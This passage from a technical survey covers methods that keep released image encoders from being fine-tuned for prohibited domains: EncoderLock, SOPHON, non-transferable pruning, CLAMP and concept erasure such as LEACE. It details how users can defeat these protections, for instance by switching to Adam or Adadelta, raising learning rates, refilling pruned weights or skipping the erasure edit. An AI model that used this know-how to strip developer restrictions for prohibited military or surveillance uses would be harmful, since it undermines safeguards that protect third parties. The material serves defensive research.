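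All five versions of the protection reduced performance most on weapons, and reduced it about as little on ordinary vehicles as on animals. Ding and colleagues again attribute this to the gun barrel. The highlighted parts of the weapon pictures fit that explanation, since the guns had less influence on the classification after protection.

The choice of authorised domain could also explain the result. ImageNette's ten classes include a rubbish lorry, a breed of dog and a fish. Training keeps the features used to recognise these, so it may also keep those used to recognise other vehicles and animals. None of the ten classes resembles a rifle, and pictures from a computer game also look less like ImageNette's photographs. A developer could separate the two explanations by repeating the experiment with guns in the authorised set, or with a prohibited domain that has no barrels.

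In either case, the damage did not match the theme as a person would understand it. The encoder has no "military" category, only features that some pictures share, so things with similar meanings can be affected to different degrees.

The highlighted pictures suggest a similar problem with incidental features. Training on GPT-4's prompts noticeably changed how the encoder used a green area in a photograph of a spaniel. Ding and colleagues suggest that the training associated green with camouflage. If so, a ban on tanks could make an encoder worse at recognising plants. One photograph is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because the contrastive loss targets whatever distinguishes the generated pictures from one another, including colours and backgrounds. Ding and colleagues also say that this loss penalises more general features than the supervised loss does, and so causes more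 damage to authorised and admissible domains.

### Deciding what the prohibition covers

Even a perfect set of pictures would cover only one version of the theme. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which examines how image classifiers fail under real-world conditions, uses three different sets of military vehicle images. The first comes from public sources, has 18 classes such as the T-72 and T-90 tanks, and consists mostly of clear photographs with the vehicle in the centre. The second has 289 vehicles cropped from three videos from Ukraine and labelled by function, such as military truck or armoured personnel carrier. The third comes from videos recorded at sites in France and Norway, and also includes civilian vehicles.

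All three sets fit the theme, but they differ in picture quality, viewpoint and labels. Ding and colleagues tested their military protection on a single set. A user with drone footage might find features that the training didn't affect, because neither the generated pictures nor the test pictures looked like drone footage.

*Test-Time Modification* (2025), which is about making image models work in new conditions, criticises methods that describe those conditions to an image generator in words. It objects that a written description may miss much of what a domain looks like, and that the number of relevant domains may have no limit. Both objections apply at least as strongly to a developer who wants to block a domain, since the user can pick whichever part of it the description missed.

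Research on unlearning in language models has made more progress with written descriptions. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove its knowledge of a subject, which requires a forget set of texts that represent the subject. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) starts with only a domain's name and has a language model write a synthetic textbook about it in three stages. The resulting forget sets worked as well as or better than sets compiled by experts, and the models kept their general abilities.

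*From Domains to Instances* (2026) uses the model that will forget a domain to write the forget set. The model first writes texts about many parts of the domain, and the developer then probes it for knowledge that these texts missed. The process uses embeddings to judge when more texts would add too little coverage to be worth generating. EncoderLock compares prompts in a similar way, but the evaluation of the forget sets also checks their relevance to the domain. Zero-shot EncoderLock could add a similar check and reject pictures that fall outside the theme.

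The rest of the approach transfers less easily to images. A language model can generate text about a subject itself, but an image encoder cannot generate pictures, so the developer has to rely on a separate generator, whose tanks may differ from those the encoder recognises. Anyone can find real pictures of tanks online, so the zero-shot version matters more for domains where possessing examples is illegal or dangerous. In those domains, the generator may be unable to make good pictures, or the developer may have no right to make them.

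Some methods avoid describing the prohibited domain. *Patronus* (2025), which protects image generators, describes an earlier method that degrades a model on domains around the authorised one and so needs less prohibited data. Like source-only training, this could also degrade the model on nearby admissible domains.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that EncoderLock still requires the developer to specify what is prohibited. They suggest that future versions could use language models that detect harmful content to identify prohibited domains automatically. That would save the developer work, but whether, say, an armoured ambulance counts as a military vehicle would then depend on the language model. GPT-4 has in effect already classified one as military, because its first list of prompts included an armoured medical evacuation vehicle with a red cross.

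A licence can prohibit a purpose, but no set of pictures can fully define one. A military user might need to recognise ordinary lorries, bridges or faces, while a museum might want to sort photographs of historic tanks. Preventing the encoder from being adapted to pictures of tanks would stop the museum but still allow much of the military work.

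## Protection when users can retrain the encoder: SOPHON and later methods

All three versions of EncoderLock assume that the user cannot change the encoder. Once a developer releases the weights, users can fine-tune the whole network. Removing information from it is then no longer enough, because the network can relearn the missing features from a user's labelled pictures of tanks. Even a network with random weights can learn from such pictures. The developer therefore has to slow relearning down or make it stall.

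MLAC tried this on a very small text encoder, and *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tried it on image networks with up to 54 million weights.

### Goals and assumed user

SOPHON has two main goals. Intactness means the network does about as well on the authorised task as it did before protection. Non-fine-tunability means fine-tuning it on the prohibited domain takes at least as much effort as training a network from scratch. The method is designed for a user who has the weights, may know about the protection, and can choose any fine-tuning method. The developer needs pictures from the prohibited domain. In the experiments, the developer and the user get different halves of the prohibited training set.

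In the notation used earlier, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\;\Big[\,\mu\,L_A(\phi)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\Phi}\,L_P\big(a(\phi)\big)\Big]$$

where $a$ is a fine-tuning procedure drawn at random from a prepared set $\Phi$, and $\mu$ sets the importance of the authorised task. This differs from the ideal objective for released weights, in which the user picks the best procedure available. An average can be high even if one procedure works well, and a real user needs only one.

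### Alternating between suppression and repair

By default, SOPHON runs for 800 rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. Make three copies of the network. Give each a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ and a batch size between 50 and 250, and either keep its last layer or replace it with a random one.
2. Train each copy for 50 steps on prohibited pictures. The copies use Adam, a popular optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes).
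3. After every step, measure how the copy does on other prohibited pictures, and add up the results.
4. Change the weights of the original network so that the copies would do worse.
5. Train the original network on a batch of authorised pictures in the ordinary way, to repair the damage from step 4.

This adds up to 120,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. To save computation, Deng and colleagues drop the second derivatives, as TAR does, and acknowledge that this may make the algorithm less accurate. They ran it on three 80 GB A100 graphics cards but don't report training times.

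### Why maximising cross-entropy is unstable

Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$, and its gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size $1-p$. In ordinary training $p$ rises towards 1, so the gradient shrinks and training stabilises. If the developer maximises this loss instead, $p$ falls towards 0 and the gradient grows towards 1, while the loss has no upper limit. Deng and colleagues show five runs in which the loss jumped, diverged or stopped being a valid number.

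They propose two replacements, both of which the developer minimises. The inverse cross-entropy is

$$-\ln(1-p)$$

and its gradient with respect to the same score has size $p$. When the network is 90% sure of the correct class, the gradient is 0.9. When it gives that class a probability of only 1%, the gradient is 0.01, so training slows down as it reaches its goal.

The other loss pulls the output towards a uniform distribution. With $C$ classes and a probability $p_j$ for class $j$, it is

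$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\ln(C\,p_j)$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to the score of class $j$ is $p_j-1/C$, which is zero when every class has the same probability. Deng and colleagues report no instability in over 200 uses of the two losses.

The uniform loss needs no labels, so it works against every classification task on the prohibited pictures. The inverse cross-entropy uses labels and targets one task. Deng and colleagues suggest that this second loss could block race classification from photographs of faces while leaving other tasks on them intact, but they did not test this.

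The inverse cross-entropy also has a weakness, because it is lowest when the network is confidently wrong. This may explain an odd result with CIFAR-10 as the prohibited domain. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the protected network's accuracy fell from 10.0% at release to 0.9% after 20 epochs (passes through the user's data). Chance accuracy is 10%, since CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. As with flipped labels, accuracy so far below chance means the output still depends on the correct answer, so a user could try choosing the class with the lowest score instead of the highest.

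### Results with different fine-tuning methods

The main experiment used CAFormer, an image network with 53.9 million weights. Deng and colleagues trained it on ImageNette, the authorised domain. CIFAR-10 was the prohibited domain. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, after 20 epochs, or 5,000 training steps. A CAFormer trained from scratch reached 62.7%.

| Released network | Fine-tune everything | New last layer, fine-tune everything | New last layer, train only that layer | ImageNette at release |
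|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 84.8 | 85.1 | 44.5 | 99.6 |
| NTL | 84.4 | 86.7 | 56.2 | 90.2 |
| SOPHON | 15.2 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 96.2 |

NTL offered no protection against fine-tuning, while SOPHON kept accuracy close to chance for all three kinds of user. SOPHON also lowered accuracy on ImageNette by 3.4 percentage points, raising the number of mistakes on the 500 test pictures from 2 to 19. Deng and colleagues did not test whether a user could still fine-tune the protected network for a permitted task.

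SOPHON also worked with other prohibited domains. After 20 epochs, accuracy was 8.8% on CINIC-10 (photographs in ten classes), 11.0% on STL-10, 11.8% on MNIST and 19.6% on SVHN. ImageNette accuracy stayed between 97.4% and 97.8% in all four cases. In all five SVHN runs, accuracy was 19.6% at every reported point from the first epoch on. The digit 1 makes up 19.6% of the SVHN test set, so these networks almost certainly classified every picture as a 1. Even a randomly initialized network learns to read house numbers from the same data, so the user's training must have got stuck.

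Deng and colleagues describe their aim as trapping the network in a local optimum that is hard to escape, where small changes to the weights bring no improvement.

### Optimisers that escape

A trap of this kind may work against one optimiser but not another. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the protected CAFormer with five optimisers for 20 epochs, and continued for another 30 epochs with the three that made progress. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10.

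| Optimiser | From scratch, 20 epochs | Unprotected, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 85.0 | 10.6 | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6 | 84.9 | 10.4 | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 84.6 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 87.3 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 89.9 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

With Adadelta and Adam, users of the protected network reached much higher accuracy than training from scratch did. With Adagrad, accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Three runs at about 76% and two still stuck at 10% would give roughly the Adagrad average and spread.

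A plausible explanation is that SOPHON leaves the network in a region where the gradients are tiny. Momentum and Nesterov move each weight in proportion to its recent gradients, so gradients a thousand times smaller move the weights a thousand times more slowly. Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam divide each weight's gradient by a measure of how large that gradient has been, which largely cancels the shrinkage.

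SOPHON's simulated users all trained with Adam, but for only 50 steps. Real users with Adam were still at 10.0% accuracy after 2,500 steps, so the protection lasted about fifty times longer than the simulation before it failed. Deng and colleagues argue that it still makes adaptation take more computation, because users needed 40 to 50 epochs to beat training from scratch, which takes only 3 or 4. The delay looks even bigger compared with the unprotected network, which reached 87.4% after one epoch with Adam. But fifty epochs on CIFAR-10 take little computation, and switching optimisers and waiting requires no special skill.

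High learning rates could also get round the protection. At a learning rate of $10^{-2}$ with Momentum, the protected network averaged 39.2% accuracy after 20 epochs and the unprotected one 41.9%, both with a spread of more than 30 points. If the failed runs on the protected network stayed at 10%, at least one other run must have passed 70%. Deng and colleagues consider this rate too high for fine-tuning, but a user can train several times and keep the best result. Changing the batch size didn't help users, whose accuracy stayed below 10% even after 20,000 updates with small batches.

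SOPHON also works on diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. Here the developer trains the simulated user's model to predict no noise. Deng and colleagues protected a model trained on CIFAR-100 against being fine-tuned to generate faces. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on celebrity photographs, its error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. Its error on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.478 to 0.500.

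### Training from scratch as the yardstick

Deng and colleagues treat training from scratch as the user's worst case, because the user can always do that instead. They count fine-tuning the protected network as a partial success for the user if it beats training from scratch but falls short of fine-tuning the original network. By that standard, the users who fine-tuned with Adam or Adadelta partly succeeded.

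The fallback also limits what a protection can achieve, because a user who gets only 15% accuracy can discard the weights and train a new CAFormer. Holding a user at 15% is therefore no safer than holding them at 62.7%. SOPHON can remove at most the advantage of pre-training, which was very small in some of the experiments. On MNIST, fine-tuning the unprotected network gave 99.0% accuracy and training from scratch gave 98.4%. SOPHON cut fine-tuned accuracy to 11.8%, but a user who trains from scratch instead loses only 0.6 percentage points.

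The advantage also depends on the network. The next table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs for five networks trained on ImageNette.

| Network | From scratch | Unprotected, fine-tuned | SOPHON, fine-tuned | ImageNette before → after protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFormer | 62.7 | 84.9 | 12.0 | 99.6 → 96.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 61.5 | 70.9 | 16.7 | 99.2 → 95.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 70.0 | 73.4 | 11.9 | 99.0 → 94.8 |
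| ResNet-18 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 12.0 | 98.6 → 95.0 |
| VGG | 78.8 | 84.6 | 18.0 | 95.4 → 91.2 |

With ResNet-18, pre-training did not help under these settings, so there was no benefit to protect. CAFormer is the most informative case, with a gap of 22 percentage points, but it is unclear which from-scratch baseline is fair. A user training from scratch would not choose CAFormer, since VGG reached 78.8% in the same 20 epochs. The protected CAFormer reached the same accuracy after 50 epochs with Adadelta, so by this comparison the user gained no accuracy by continuing to fine-tune it instead of training VGG from scratch.

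These advantages are modest because ImageNette has only about 13,000 training pictures. With a model like DINOv3, a protection that fails after fifty epochs of fine-tuning would leave users almost the whole advantage of pre-training.

### Removing weights: non-transferable pruning

SOPHON keeps all the network's weights and is designed to make training fail. Ruyi Ding, who also led the work on EncoderLock, has instead deleted weights to try to make the network less useful for retraining. In *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024), Ding, Su and colleagues assume that the user has full control of the network, some labelled prohibited data and enough computing power to fine-tune the whole network. In their example, the buyer of a smart camera extracts its face-recognition network and retrains it to make deepfakes.

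Pruning means setting weights to zero, usually to make a network smaller. A heavily pruned network may keep only what its original task needs. Ding and colleagues first tried pruning the smallest weights of a ResNet-18 trained on USPS digits. Heavy pruning made the network less useful for other domains but also badly damaged its accuracy on USPS. Mild pruning sometimes made the network more useful for other domains.

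Their full method therefore chooses the weights while training on both domains. The loss has an authorised part, a capped prohibited part as in NTL, and a new term that measures how well the classes separate in the prohibited embeddings:

$$R=\gamma\,\frac{\sum_{c}\|\bar z_c-\bar z\|}{\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\|z_i-\bar z_c\|}$$

Here $\bar z_c$ is the average embedding of class $c$, $\bar z$ is the average of these class averages, and $\gamma$ is a fixed weight. The numerator is large when the classes are far apart, and the denominator is large when each class is spread out. Training lowers $R$, so the class averages move closer together and the classes spread out and overlap.

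This targets the flaw that let new heads undo NTL. In the earlier invented example, where each prohibited digit shrank to a single point, $R$ would be infinite. However, a low $R$ does not guarantee that the classes are mixed. Suppose half the 3s land at −1 and half at 1, while half the 8s land at −2 and half at 2. Both averages are 0, so $R$ is 0, but a head that uses the distance from zero can tell the digits apart perfectly. Ding and colleagues prove that some encoder with the lowest possible $R$ makes two equally common classes indistinguishable. They do not prove that every such encoder does, or that training will find one that does.

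To delete weights during training, they use a standard technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers. It keeps two copies of the weights and repeats three steps:

1. Train one copy to lower the loss, with a penalty for straying from the other copy.
2. Update the other copy to match the trained one, but set small values to zero and shrink the rest. With a threshold of 0.01, a weight of 0.004 becomes 0 and a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.29.
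3. Record how much the copies still disagree, and use this record to pull them together in the next round.

By default, training stops when the loss converges or 99% of the weights are zero. The method does not simulate a user, so it should need much less computation than SOPHON. Ding and colleagues used 10% of the data from each domain and a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, but they give no training time either. They warn that the method is sensitive to its settings, including the cap on the prohibited loss and the weight $\gamma$.

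### Measuring success over many data sizes

A pre-trained network may help a user with 100 pictures a lot and a user with 100,000 not at all. Ding and colleagues therefore fine-tune the released network on prohibited datasets of many sizes, train another from scratch on the same data, and plot both accuracies against the logarithm of dataset size. Their measure, SLC-AUC, is the area between the two curves. It is positive if the released network does better than the one trained from scratch and negative if it does worse.

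In an invented example, fine-tuning gives 60%, 80% and 90% with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pictures, and training from scratch gives 20%, 60% and 90%. The gaps are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. With base-10 logarithms and straight lines between the points, the area is

$$\frac{0.4+0.2}{2}+\frac{0.2+0}{2}=0.4$$

Ding and colleagues tested 20 pairs of digit sets on VGG-11. The averages, calculated from their figures, are 1.04 for NTL, 1.27 for CUTI-domain and −0.40 for pruning. NTL and CUTI-domain were positive on every pair, and pruning was negative on 16. Pruning failed most clearly between SVHN and SYN-D, at about 0.5 in both directions. EncoderLock also did worst on these two sets.

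A negative score adds no security over a score of zero, and negative values can hide failures when averaged with positive ones. If the released network helps a user with 100 pictures and hinders one with 10,000, the area may be zero even though the first user has gained. It would be better to count only the dataset sizes at which fine-tuning the network helps.

The scores also depend on how well the user trains. Ding and colleagues measured them with Adam at a single learning rate, $10^{-3}$. In a separate test with MNIST authorised and USPS prohibited, they fine-tuned the CUTI-domain network at three learning rates, and its accuracy on USPS rose from 56% at $10^{-3}$ to 96% at $10^{-5}$. The pruned network's accuracy stayed between 21% and 32% at all three.

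On digits, accuracy on the authorised task fell by 0.50% with MNIST-M authorised and did not fall with SYN-D authorised. The loss was larger on photographs, for which Ding and colleagues used ImageNette and ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds. With ImageNette authorised, accuracy on it fell from 83.3% to 81.7%, and a user could reach 43.7% on the dogs, compared with 64.8% for a network trained on them without protection. With the dogs authorised, as in the running example, accuracy on them fell from 64.8% to 58.6%. The user still reached 68.7% on ImageNette, so the restriction was weak despite the larger loss of accuracy on the authorised task.

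Pruning also worked less well on networks pre-trained without labels, as the DINO models are. After pruning, two of these three networks still showed visible clusters for the prohibited classes. Ding and colleagues suggest that this is because contrastive pre-training separates classes more strongly.

It is also unclear how permanent the deletion is. Ding and colleagues attribute the protection partly to the pruned network's smaller capacity, but the deleted weights are stored as zeros in the released file, so a user can restore the full capacity by replacing them with small random values before fine-tuning. The remaining weights would still hold the authorised features, and whether those features help would depend on how similar the two domains are.

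### Limiting fine-tuning of any length: CLAMP

SOPHON's protection wore off after thousands of training steps, because the developer had the compute to simulate only 50. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* also tries to trap the user's training in a poor minimum, by limiting how much several steps can lower the harmful loss. In *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (2026), Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues aim to limit training of any length. They assume the user has the weights and can run thousands of updates. Their method, CLAMP, changes the released network so that harmful training becomes locally contractive, meaning each update is smaller than the one before.

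A geometric series shows why this could help. Suppose that the developer simulates $K$ steps, the last of which moves the weights by a distance $d_K$, and that every later step is at most $\rho$ times as long as the previous one, with $\rho<1$. All later steps together then move the weights by at most

$$d_K\,(\rho+\rho^2+\rho^3+\dots)=d_K\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With $d_K=0.01$ and $\rho=0.9$, this is 0.09, however many steps the user trains for. If the slope of the loss never exceeds $G$, the user can lower the loss by at most another $0.09\,G$. CLAMP uses a similar bound to estimate the user's total improvement over infinitely many steps, and trains the network to keep that estimate low.

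The updates have to shrink to almost nothing while the harmful loss is still high, because updates also shrink when training succeeds, as in the earlier example of a bowl-shaped loss. This is why the estimate of the user's improvement matters.

CLAMP also penalises the curvature of the loss along the directions that harmful training would follow. To save computation, it does this without the full matrix of second derivatives. One common way is to compare the gradients at two nearby points. The developer still has to simulate some fine-tuning, but the bound covers the steps beyond the simulation.

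Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstood long fine-tuning on image classifiers, image generators and language models. They also report that the protected models stayed useful for permitted tasks and that users could still fine-tune them for those tasks, which Deng and colleagues had not tested for SOPHON.

The bound holds only while the updates keep shrinking, which depends partly on the user's training settings. On a bowl with curvature $h$, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the length of each update by $|1-\alpha h|$. If $h=1$, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.9, and the updates shrink. A learning rate of 3 gives a factor of 2, so the updates double each time and soon carry the weights out of the region that the developer shaped. Training may then fail, or it may settle on weights that suit the user better. An optimiser such as Adam, which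 rescales its gradients, can also keep taking long steps where plain gradient descent would slow down. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the learning rate against CLAMP in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* and found that it matters in practice.

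## Removing information from embeddings, and what authorised tasks lose

SOPHON and CLAMP try to stop the user's training from reaching a good classifier, so a user who finds a better way to train may still get one. Linear concept erasure instead edits the embeddings so that no linear head can predict a chosen label better than a constant guess, however long the user trains. Researchers developed it mainly for fairness and interpretability, where the label might be a person's gender, but the same mathematics applies when the label is a type of military vehicle.

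Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when this guarantee holds and found the smallest edit that achieves it.

### When a linear head has nothing to use

Let $z$ be an embedding and $g$ a prohibited label that is 0 or 1. "Better than a constant guess" here means a lower expected loss, for any loss that is convex in the head's score. This includes the usual cross-entropy. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear head can do better exactly when every component of the embedding has zero covariance with the label. For a two-way label,

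$$\text{Cov}(z,g)=p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $p$ is the share of examples with $g=1$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average embeddings of the two groups. Zero covariance therefore means that both groups have the same average embedding.

If two groups have the same average embedding, no linear head can achieve a lower convex loss in distinguishing them than giving everyone the same score. A linear head's average score over a group is its score for the group's average embedding, so both groups have the same average score. By convexity, each group's average loss is at least the loss from giving everyone that average score.

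Equal averages are also necessary. The best constant guess under cross-entropy gives every example the probability $p$. Starting from there, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the head's weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-g)\,z\big]=-\text{Cov}(z,g)$$

If this is not zero, one small training step lowers the loss, and the head has beaten the constant.

### The smallest edit

Let $\mu$ be the average of all embeddings, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, and $c=\text{Cov}(z,g)$. For a two-way label, the LEACE edit simplifies to

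$$r(z)=z-c\,\frac{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}$$

The fraction's numerator is the best linear guess of $g$ from $z$, apart from a constant. The edit shifts the embedding along $c$ just enough to cancel this guess. The numerator's covariance with $g$ is $c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c$, so the edited embedding's covariance with $g$ is $c-c=0$.

Many other edits also bring the covariance to zero. Belrose and colleagues prove that, among those that multiply the embedding by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE moves the embeddings by the smallest average squared distance. Their example has four embeddings, (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2), with labels 1, −1, 1 and −1. The first number is unrelated to the label, and the second is the first plus the label. Setting the second number to zero removes the label and moves the embeddings by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE removes the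 label by replacing the second number with a copy of the first, which moves them by an average squared distance of 1.

The edit removes at most $k-1$ directions for $k$ classes. For ten types of military vehicle, that would be at most nine of the 4,096 directions in a DINOv3 embedding. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of the biographies that Henderson and colleagues used for task blocking. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than by guessing. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3% with the old head, and training a new head raised it to 78.1%.

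The guarantee has gaps even for linear heads. It holds on the data the developer used to fit the edit, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not automatically hold on new data. It also covers only the labels used to fit the edit. If the developer erases ten types of vehicle, a user who merges them into tanks and lorries will also fail to train a linear head, but one who tries to tell different models of tank apart may succeed.

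A higher loss does not always mean lower accuracy. Suppose embeddings are single numbers. In one group, 90% are −1 and 10% are 9, and in the other, 90% are 1 and 10% are −9. Both groups average 0, so training with cross-entropy ends in a constant guess, but a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of the examples correctly. A user could find that threshold by limiting all values to between −1 and 1 before training.

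Finally, the edit is applied after the encoder, so a user who has the weights can skip it unless the developer merges it into the last layer. Even then, the user can fine-tune the network. The guarantee is therefore most useful when users can access the encoder only through an interface.

### Heads with a second layer

Linear erasure does nothing about information that only a non-linear head can use. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of $z_1z_2$. The positive class contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative class contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so every linear head fails and LEACE changes nothing. But a head with one hidden layer can compute

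$$|z_1+z_2|-|z_1-z_2|$$

which is 2 for the positive class and −2 for the negative one. Each absolute value takes two ordinary hidden units, since $|t|=\max(0,t)+\max(0,-t)$, so four units are enough to classify every example correctly.

The developer could instead train the encoder against a non-linear head, but Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that this can fail without visible signs during training. They trained an encoder on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. An adversary, a head with one hidden layer, learnt to predict the author's race, gender or age from the embeddings, while the encoder learnt to make it fail. (The race labels were predictions based on the author's words and location.) The adversary's accuracy settled around 50%, which is chance because both classes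 were equally common. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets.

| Authorised task | Prohibited label | New classifier, encoder trained without adversary (%) | New classifier, encoder trained with adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
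| Mentions | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed very little information about gender and age, although the adversary's score suggested it had removed all of it. This is probably because the adversary is trained on an encoder that changes at every step, whereas the new classifier can be trained on a fixed one for as long as necessary. The new classifier scored slightly higher still on tweets that neither network had seen, with 59.7% instead of 56.0% for race in the sentiment task.

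Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary's loss, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the remaining accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the authorised task. Restarting the adversary from random weights every few epochs didn't improve the result further. EncoderLock also uses fresh heads, but it trains each one while the encoder is frozen, which should make them stronger adversaries. A user who needs reliable answers would gain little from 56% accuracy, but these results show that a developer can't use the training adversary's score to measure how much information is left.

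### Erasing information from every head

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes protection against non-linear heads as "largely an open problem". Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can provide this protection in general without damaging the embeddings, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the label in encrypted form, and a developer who couldn't decrypt it wouldn't know what to remove.

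*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much could survive if erasure were perfect. If the edited embedding $\tilde z$ reveals nothing about $g$, then

$$I(\tilde z;z)\le H(z\mid g)$$

so at most the information in $z$ that is not about $g$ remains. In a small example, two women have embeddings 1 and 2, and two men have embeddings 3 and 4. Mapping 1 and 3 to one point and 2 and 4 to another hides gender completely and keeps one of the original two bits. The method does the same on a larger scale by mapping each group separately onto a common distribution. It needs an estimate of each group's distribution, which is hard to get for embeddings with thousands of numbers. On synthetic data it kept much more information than earlier non-linear methods did, while LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked the label.

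*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) instead extends the covariance condition. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which in effect adds up the squared covariances between many smooth functions of the embedding and functions of the label. In the example with the sign of $z_1z_2$, one such function of the embedding would be close to $z_1z_2$. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the label are independent, and then no head can predict the label better than guessing. The paper's method, Obliviator, passes the embeddings through a series of small networks. Each network lowers the HSIC between the embeddings and the prohibited label while keeping the embeddings dependent on the original ones and, if the developer has them, on the authorised labels.

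On the biographies and two tweet tasks, this brought the best of several non-linear classifiers down to about chance, while the best earlier method left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. With embeddings from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, hiding gender lowered profession accuracy only mildly when the method had the profession labels, but removed more of the profession information when it didn't. This matters for a general-purpose encoder because its developer doesn't have labels for most of the tasks users will bring.

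The result is much stronger than a test with one adversary, but it is still a test, because the developer can only estimate HSIC from a finite sample using smooth functions. In the earlier example with two digits at 5.00001 and 5.00002, a function that changes slowly takes almost the same value at both, so HSIC would be nearly zero unless the developer rescaled the embeddings first. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee against non-linear heads for embeddings that are independent of the label and still allow reconstruction of the original. The guarantee depends on training achieving that independence.

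### Two questions about the same inputs

Even perfect erasure can harm the authorised task when the task's correct label partly reveals the erased attribute, as being a surgeon partly reveals gender. Let $y$ be an authorised label that is also 0 or 1, such as whether a person is a surgeon, and suppose that $y=1$ for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. If the embeddings hide $g$ completely, no head can always predict $y$ correctly from them.

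Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove how large the loss must be. Write $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the base rates, meaning the shares of the two groups with $y=1$, and $e_1$ and $e_0$ for a head's error rates in the two groups. If the embeddings are independent of $g$, so are the head's predictions, and it must predict $y=1$ for the same share $q$ of both groups. A group in which 70% of the true answers are positive but only 50% of the predictions are must contain at least 20% errors. In general $e_1\ge|p_1-q|$ and $e_0\ge|p_0-q|$, so

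$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;|p_1-q|+|q-p_0|\;\ge\;|p_1-p_0|$$

With base rates of 70% and 30%, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 40%, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more, however good the encoder and the head are.

No better bound is possible in this example, because an encoder could report the true answer for the 70% group and, for the 30% group, report "yes" for all the true positives and four in seven of the negatives. It would then report "yes" for 70% of each group, which hides the group completely, with error rates of 0% and 40%. If the 30% group makes up only a tenth of the data, overall accuracy is 96%, so a developer who checks only the average would miss most of the damage.

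Allowing some leakage weakens the bound. Suppose the best possible head identifies $g$ with accuracy $A$ when the groups are equally common. The shares of positive predictions in the two groups can then differ by up to $2A-1$, and the bound becomes

$$e_0+e_1\ge|p_1-p_0|-(2A-1)$$

If the developer tolerates 60% accuracy on the prohibited label, the minimum in the example falls from 40% to 20%. The bound is zero when the base rates are equal, so it does not imply any loss.

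Zhao and Gordon also trained networks to predict from US census data whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, with an adversary that tried to identify the person's sex. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. As they increased the adversary's weight, the sum of the error rates for men and women rose from 27.5% to 36.0%. This agrees with the theory but hardly tests it, because the sum was already above the theoretical minimum of 19.7% before they added the adversary. The bound did not require the extra errors, which came from the training method or from related information that it removed.

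When men and women enter a profession at different rates, the bound implies some loss for any model that hides gender completely. This also qualifies a conclusion of Akbari and colleagues, who take the mild loss with DeepSeek embeddings as a sign that the trade-off comes from what a particular model has learnt and not necessarily from a real link between profession and gender. Better embeddings can reduce only the avoidable part of the loss.

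LEACE can avoid most of this cost because it doesn't make the embeddings independent of $g$. He and colleagues prove a related limit for linear heads. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average embeddings of people with $y=1$ and $y=0$, and suppose that within each of these classes both groups have the same average. The overall averages of the two groups then differ by

$$(p_1-p_0)(m_1-m_0)$$

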